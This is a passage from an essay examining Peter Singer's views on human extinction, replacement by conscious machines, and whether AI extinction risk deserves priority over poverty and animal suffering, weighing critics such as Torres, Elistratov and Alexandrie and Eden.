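He doesn't think he needs to settle the matter to care about extinction. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) imagine someone who finds the prior existence view more plausible but admits they could be wrong, and so might give a possible future life 10 per cent of the value of a present one. A tenth of Sagan's 500 trillion is 50 trillion, which is still more than 6,000 times the number of people now alive. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that reducing the risk would often be highly cost-effective, provided we have some idea of how to do it.

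The hedge works only if future lives are good on the whole, which Singer called a reasonable assumption on the podcast. It is a bigger assumption for him than for most people, given what he thinks humans do to animals. The 2013 essay describes countless generations of humans living "rich and fulfilling lives" and never mentions the animals they might farm. Gail Merten (2016) raised this problem in a review of Singer's next book on the subject. By Singer's figure, the United States alone raises and kills 9.1 billion animals a year for food. Merten suggested that the suffering we cause may well outweigh whatever value our existence has, in which case a large asteroid impact might be something to hope for.

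### Replacement by machines

Singer does consider animals in the last chapter of that next book, *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He writes that the evolution of superior intelligence in humans was good for humans and bad for chimpanzees. He considers it debatable whether it was good overall, but says it may prove to have been if human life is positive enough to offset the suffering we have inflicted on animals and if life gets better for both. He then applies the comparison to AI, with humans in the position of the chimpanzees.

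Most effective altruists use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Singer points out that this does not mean human beings specifically, so the replacement of our species by another form of conscious intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". Even if the machines killed every living human, those deaths would, in his view, be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom see in extinction. He concludes that whether AI is friendly to us matters less than whether it is friendly to promoting the wellbeing of all sentient beings, itself included.

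The passage is on page 176 of the book. Pablo Stafforini's online collection of quotations has two entries for it, both with that page number. One credits the book, under a slightly wrong title, and the other credits *The logic of effective altruism*, an article Singer published in Boston Review in July 2015. The page number belongs to the book, whose chapter on extinction runs from page 165 to page 178, according to Merten's page references.

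On the 2013 account, extinction is bad because people die and because an enormous number of happy lives never happen. If conscious machines live happily in place of those future humans, and similar interests get the same weight whoever has them, then the second and much larger loss disappears. Singer's other views make this conclusion hard to avoid. A hedonist who insisted that the loss remains would have to count a machine's happiness for less because the machine isn't human, which is what Singer means by speciesism.

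The deaths of seven billion people would still be a loss even if machines succeeded us. They are a "very small part" of the total loss only by comparison with trillions of lives, and Singer isn't recommending them. It is also hard to see how the machines in his example could be friendly in his sense. Humans are sentient, so killing them all would be strong evidence that an AI did not care about the wellbeing of sentient beings in general. His argument fits a gentler replacement much better, in which people have fewer children over several centuries while machines multiply.

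Singer had examined the same reasoning about animals in *Practical Ethics*, where he discusses the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen. Stephen defended eating bacon on the ground that without demand for it there would be no pigs. The meat eater has one happy pig killed but pays for another to be raised. Singer grants that a utilitarian who accepts the total view must agree with this in principle, at least for animals with pleasant lives. As a preference utilitarian he could exempt people, because a self-aware being wants to go on living, and creating someone else does not make up for frustrating that want. He lost this exemption when he later adopted hedonism. A hedonist can still object to the grief and fear that killing causes, and to the loss of the happiness the victim would have had, but the happiness of successors could in principle outweigh all of that.

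In 2011 he also challenged Stephen's modern followers, who wanted to eat meat. If creating happy life is good, he asked, shouldn't we eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals? The same question becomes a problem for Singer himself if we replace the animals with machines. By 2015 he had an answer, but few of Stephen's followers would like it.

### What the claim assumes

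Bostrom's phrase includes "intelligent", and Singer adds "conscious". If the successors felt nothing, their civilisation would be worth no more to a hedonist than a dead planet, however much science they did, and the replacement would be as bad as any other extinction. (Bostrom's full definition also covers this case, because it includes the permanent loss of most of the potential of intelligent life.) Singer's only test for machine consciousness is inconclusive for language models, so nobody could use it to confirm that the successors were conscious. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the machines were conscious would have to halve the expected value of their future, because everything of value would be lost if they were not.

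The successors' lives also have to go well. Conscious machines could be miserable, or could treat other beings the way humans treat chickens, and in either case a larger population of them would make things worse. Singer allows for this by asking how the AI would treat every sentient being it encounters, a demanding standard that humanity does not currently meet.

Merten asked why Singer seems to assume that no species with valuable lives would evolve after us. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs may have made room for humans, and a less violent species might come next. This possibility fits Singer's argument better than she may have intended. If conscious successors made of silicon can save most of the value of the future, so can conscious successors that evolve from rats, and they would have a billion years to evolve. So Singer would need to multiply the loss from an asteroid by the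 probability that no such successors ever appear.

Singer discussed successors again in June 2025 on Daniel Faggella's podcast, in a series about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. Faggella (2025) titled the episode *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. The 2015 passage is a better guide to Singer's position than the host's title, though one would expect a hedonist to want joy for a successor.

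### Torres and the case against

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad. A superintelligence killing more than 8 billion people would be unimaginably terrible because of the suffering and the lives cut short. But if it persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the species faded out over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened on these views. Further-loss views hold that losing what would otherwise have existed is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be an improvement, though most of them would condemn killing people to bring it about.

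Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Singer's 2013 essay expresses a further-loss view, and Torres quotes it as an example, calling its three authors longtermists. Torres adds in a footnote that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism, citing *The Hinge of History* (2021), a column in which Singer warns against treating extinction risk as humanity's overriding concern. The label was already a little too strong in 2013, because the essay supplies the main premise of longtermism but leaves open what our priorities should be.

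Torres does not discuss Singer's claim about replacement, but does discuss the definitions that make such a claim possible. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres observes that, under such a definition, a machine could exterminate *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Two people who both say we should avoid extinction may then want opposite things. This warning is fair, but it applies less to Singer than to Greaves and MacAskill, because he says that the humans would be gone and asks how much would be lost, without calling the machines human.

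On an equivalence view, the deaths are all that is bad about extinction, so they can't be a very small part of the loss, and happy machines would do nothing for the people who died. But Torres, who holds this view, would have no objection if everyone alive chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it. Henry Sidgwick, whose ethics Singer has largely adopted, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". People who agree more with Sidgwick here, but also recoil from the thought of machines taking over, need a reason to value humanity beyond the number of happy lives.

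Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the view of some philosophers that existing things of value call for conservation, and that humanity is one of them. If so, we can have reason to keep humanity going even when something equally good could replace it, much as one might refuse to swap an old cathedral for a better new one. This view need not be speciesist, since the same person could want to conserve blue whales and could give full weight to the pain of a whale or a machine. Singer would still reject it, because he thinks that only the experiences of sentient beings are good in themselves, and a species has no experiences.

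## Whether preventing extinction by AI should come before helping those who suffer now

Singer agrees with longtermists that the end of intelligent life would be an enormous loss. He disagrees with many of them about AI because he doubts that anyone knows how to make a machine takeover less likely. He has made this objection about tractability since at least 2015.

### Singer's remarks from 2015 to 2019

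That year the journalist Dylan Matthews asked him which existential risk concerned him most. Singer chose an asteroid impact because he thought it had the most convincing remedy. NASA was already looking for objects on a collision course, and people could then work out how to deflect one. He was less sure what to do about bioterrorism, and he found it very hard to see what anyone could do at that stage to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

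He wrote about the subject at greater length in April 2016, in the World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, and Microsoft had turned off its chatbot Tay after users taught it to praise Hitler. Singer concluded that software that does well in a game with fixed rules may go badly wrong in the real world. He then cited a survey by Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, who had asked AI experts when machines would match human intelligence. The median answers were a 50 per cent chance by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Singer advised readers not to take these figures too seriously, since only 31 per cent of the experts had replied and AI researchers have an incentive to play up their field.

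Even so, he thought there was a case for starting to think about how to design AI that takes account of all sentient beings, including any conscious machines. He ended with Bostrom's fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests, and who go looking for an owl egg before working out how to tame an owl. Singer told his readers not to be like the sparrows. The fable is as good an argument for early safety research as most longtermists have offered. But in the essay he asked people only to think about the problem, and his later complaints were mostly about money.

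Singer's best-known forecast comes from *Philosopher Peter Singer on AI, Transhumanism and Ethics*, a conversation with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov posted on 1 June 2018. Singer said that climate change was probably his biggest fear and that AI was far less immediate. He put an AI takeover somewhere between 50 and 100 years away, or from about 2068 to 2118, but added that he had no real knowledge of the matter and was reporting what others had said. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research. Although none of this amounts to a takeover, 2068 now looks very late as the earliest date for one.

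By August 2019 Singer had also told the Oxford Political Review, in a video interview, that too much was going into "rather speculative long-termism". He was less critical that December, when Wiblin and colleagues interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He accepted that there are good reasons to try to secure a good long-term future, and said he would be happy to see significant resources go to asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. He was more hesitant about AI. Some researchers had told him that human-level AI was perhaps 50 years off, in which case people would know much more about how to align it in 20 or 30 years. Wiblin replied that forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, so somebody should be working on the problem now as insurance. Singer said he had no objection to that, but that it called for a "relatively modest kind of investment" and should not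 become the public face of effective altruism.

Singer's last worry was about recruitment, since he thought that few people respond to talk of extinction while many respond to poverty. He had seen people join the animal movement because they loved cats and dogs and later take up the cause of farm animals. He expected that some who came to effective altruism to help the poor would likewise end up working on the long-term future. Wiblin pointed out that the two causes need different movements, because almost anyone can usefully give to a poverty charity, while preventing extinction depends more on a small number of researchers, officials and sophisticated donors. Wiblin wondered whether the longtermists should use another name, and Singer thought that might help.

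### Elistratov's reply

Yaroslav Elistratov had answered the "speculative" remark that August in *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?*, published in the Oxford Political Review. He took his standard from Singer, who had said in another interview that a 1 per cent risk of extinction would definitely justify action. The experts in Bostrom and Müller's survey had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 18 per cent. Their estimate would have to be eighteen times too high for the risk to be only 1 per cent.

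Singer's complaint about incentives isn't enough to support that conclusion. Researchers who want funding have a reason to say that powerful AI is coming soon, but less reason to say that it may kill everyone. The low response rate is a stronger objection, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

But how much to spend on a risk also depends on whether the spending would reduce it. If the risk would stay at 18 per cent whatever anyone did, the money would be better spent on malaria. Singer had made this point too, saying that it was hard to know how we could prevent a disaster "with our present state of knowledge". Elistratov replied that not knowing the solution is a reason to do research. He added that people who feel no pressure because they have decades left will eventually run out of time. He also asked why Singer treated climate change as urgent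 when its worst effects were about as distant as the arrival of human-level AI. Singer could answer that we already know cutting emissions would help. He has no such easy answer to the argument for research, because the purpose of research is to find out what would help.

Elistratov's examples show how such donations could go wrong, though. He thought organisations including MIRI, a research institute, and OpenAI were worth funding, even at the expense of charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. OpenAI has since become one of the leading builders of the systems he was worried about. A donor who took his advice in 2019 still cannot be sure whether the gift lowered the risk or raised it.

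### "The Hinge of History"

Singer made his objection more political in this column of 8 October 2021, a response to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that we may be living at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, possibly by digital minds, and that there is a good chance the process will begin this century. Derek Parfit had similarly written that we live during "the hinge of history", though he allowed a few centuries for it.

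Singer considered the objection that humans are once again imagining themselves at the centre of things, and that somebody else will fill the galaxy if we don't. There is no sign of anybody else, and Karnofsky relied on work by Oxford researchers suggesting that intelligent life is so rare that we may be alone in the galaxy. Singer had once written that astronomy shows our place in the universe to be not particularly significant, but he granted that the choices of people alive now might affect billions of stars for billions of years.

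Following Torres, Singer warned that when people judge everything by its effect on extinction, other problems seem almost insignificant and nearly any measure that improves the odds of survival seems justified. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis used the promise of a thousand-year Reich to justify murder. Singer did not suggest that any longtermist of his day would tolerate atrocities, but he added that Marx hadn't expected a terror in his name either.

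Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked the comparison. One said that it would count against any view that ranks some problems above others, since all such views are open to abuse. Somebody could have told the young Singer, for example, that if people realised how many billions of animals suffer, they might use his philosophy to justify genocide. Another thought longtermism belongs as plausibly with the movements that have widened the circle of moral concern as with utopian ideologies. He added that if a view is dangerous but true, the right response is to present it carefully.

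These readers are right that the comparison is not evidence against longtermism, but it does show one way longtermism differs from the animal movement. Campaigners against battery cages can count the cages to see whether they are succeeding, but nobody alive today will see whether a sacrifice made now helped to populate the galaxy. A believer in longtermism may therefore never come across evidence that he should stop.

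However, Singer is badly placed to press this point. A third reader observed that some moral views forbid atrocities on principle, while utilitarians reject them only because they expect the consequences to be bad. In the 2019 interview, Singer said he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if this would reveal where a nuclear bomb was and save millions of people. He therefore has to explain why saving trillions of future people could not justify something worse. His best explanation is that real fanatics can never know that their acts will save people, as the torturer in the imagined case does.

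Singer concluded in the column that when we try to reduce the risk of extinction, we should choose means that also benefit people now and in the near future. He thought relieving poverty and providing schooling would be "as likely to move things in the right direction" as nearly any other measure if we are at the hinge of history, and worthwhile even if we are not.

One of the Forum's readers thought it extremely unlikely that relieving poverty reduces existential risk as much as work aimed directly at it, such as AI safety research. That seems right, at least for AI. Better schools and clinics could help the world get through a pandemic, but it is much harder to see how they would stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal, and Singer doesn't try to explain it. His wording also doesn't address the size of the effect, since one measure could reduce the risk a thousand times more than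 another that is equally likely to reduce it.

In *Living in the Hinge of History* (2022), the philosopher Dustin Crummett supports the conclusion better than Singer did. Crummett is sympathetic to longtermism and wants some people to be funded to work on AI and biotechnology. But he argues that the amount of productive work in these fields is limited, and that many people have no talent for it. Those people may best improve the distant future by spreading good values and building more just societies now, so that later generations handle their crises better. On this view, both kinds of work should go ahead, and the dispute is about how soon extra money for AI safety stops doing much good.

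### What a million dollars would have to achieve

Some made-up but realistic numbers show how much depends on that. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200 people, and suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Spending the $1 million on preventing extinction then does more good in expectation if it cuts the risk by more than 200 divided by a trillion, or 2 in 10 billion.

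This calculation depends on how much the money reduces the risk. The size of the risk matters only because it limits the possible reduction. Imagine a $10 billion research programme that would lower the risk by one percentage point if it worked. If it were certain to work, each million dollars would cut the risk by one in a million on average and save a million lives in expectation, 5,000 times as many as the charity. The programme would therefore do better than the charity if its chance of working were above 1 in 5,000.

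That seems to favour the longtermists strongly, and it means that Singer can't simply say it is hard to know what would help. But a programme can also backfire, as a donation to OpenAI may have done. If this programme were almost as likely to raise the risk by a point as to lower it by a point, the two possibilities would nearly cancel, and the decision would depend on a difference in probability that no experiment could detect, whereas researchers can test in a trial whether bed nets save children. The figure of a trillion should also be reduced in the case of AI, since on Singer's view happy, conscious machines that replaced us would preserve much of the value of the future.

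Elistratov quotes a principle that Singer once offered for such cases: when distant consequences are too uncertain, we should go by the near ones that we can predict. This is hard to reconcile with the view that we should maximise expected welfare, because an uncertain benefit still has an expected value. Singer recognises the problem. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen described a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Taking the gamble raises expected welfare every time, but anyone who keeps taking it will almost certainly end with nothing. Singer replied that in the real world we should not play double or nothing, and that he did not claim to have solved the paradox.

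In a 2025 chapter, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that future people count fully and that there may be an astronomical number of them. They object instead that the sum credits the charity with 200 lives but leaves out those people's descendants. The usual justification is that population recovers after any loss short of extinction, so saving a few people today doesn't change how many are alive in a thousand years. Alexandrie and Eden find that standard economic models of fertility mostly don't support this.

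In one such model, the number of children people have depends on custom and not on income, so a population that loses half its members stays permanently half as large as it would have been. By the same reasoning, saving 200 people out of 8 billion makes every later generation larger by the same proportion, which amounts to 25,000 out of a trillion future people. To do better, prevention must cut the risk of extinction by 250 in 10 billion, 125 times the reduction needed before.

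In the Malthusian model, by contrast, limited natural resources cap the population, so it recovers from a disaster. But permanently enlarging the supply of resources also permanently enlarges the population, so preventing deaths is no longer the only good way to add future lives. In a third model, recovery depends on the size of the shock. Alexandrie and Eden's most general argument concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion, such as a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and destroys half its factories. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay the same, people choose to have the same number of children, and the population never makes up the loss.

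AI safety may still be a better use of money than bed nets. The research programme above would easily meet the higher threshold if it had a 1 in 10 chance of working and no chance of backfiring. Alexandrie and Eden also warn against taking such estimates literally, and their general method for comparing risks assumes that governments already divide their spending sensibly between them, which is hard to believe of a risk as new as AI. But they do show that the size of the future doesn't by itself make preventing extinction incomparably more important than other causes. If saving a child also adds to the future, the size of the future counts in favour of both, and we again have to compare what each million dollars can change.

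### Singer's position since 2023

Singer talked to Cowen on 25 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. He said that he was no expert on the risk from artificial general intelligence but thought effective altruists put too much emphasis on it. He suspected that many people in AI like this sort of problem and find aligning a superintelligence more interesting than the suffering of animals in factory farms. He may be right about them, but an interesting problem can also be urgent. He also feared that people who learn to ignore present suffering will become more callous and so make the long-term future worse. Longtermists would have to take this objection seriously if it were true, but he offered no evidence for it.

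Singer nevertheless signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, according to which reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) came out on 30 May, five days after the conversation with Cowen. The two positions are compatible, because governments can do far more about AI even if one charitable movement already gives it too much attention, and the statement doesn't rank AI above poverty. But it would be odd for him to call for a global effort if he thought nobody could reduce the risk, so his signature suggests that his doubts about tractability have limits. In 2024 he also wrote an article for Project Syndicate on the themes of a conference in Montenegro on existential risks, which the Center for the Study of Bioethics helped organise.

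He was still undecided in April 2026, when Carroll raised the subject on *Mindscape*. Carroll complained that some effective altruists think the best thing anyone can do is to give them money to save the world from AI. Singer called this a little unfair, but said he had "mixed feelings" about the work. He said we can be more certain of doing good by tackling poverty and factory farming, whereas efforts to stop a superintelligent AI from causing our extinction are much more speculative. But he added that if there is a chance of quintillions of happy beings in future centuries or millennia, losing them would be tragic, so it is "not obvious" that people who give preventing extinction a high priority are wrong.

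Singer did not mention how far AI had come since he first raised his doubts. In 2019 he expected that people would better understand how to align AI once they had a clearer idea of how it would come about. They have a much clearer idea now, and researchers can run experiments on powerful systems that did not exist then. By his own reasoning, the case for waiting is weaker than it was, whether or not the experiments succeed. But he told Carroll that it is still very difficult to know how anyone is helping to reduce this particular risk. He takes bioterrorism and nuclear war much more seriously, as dangers that people can actually do something about.
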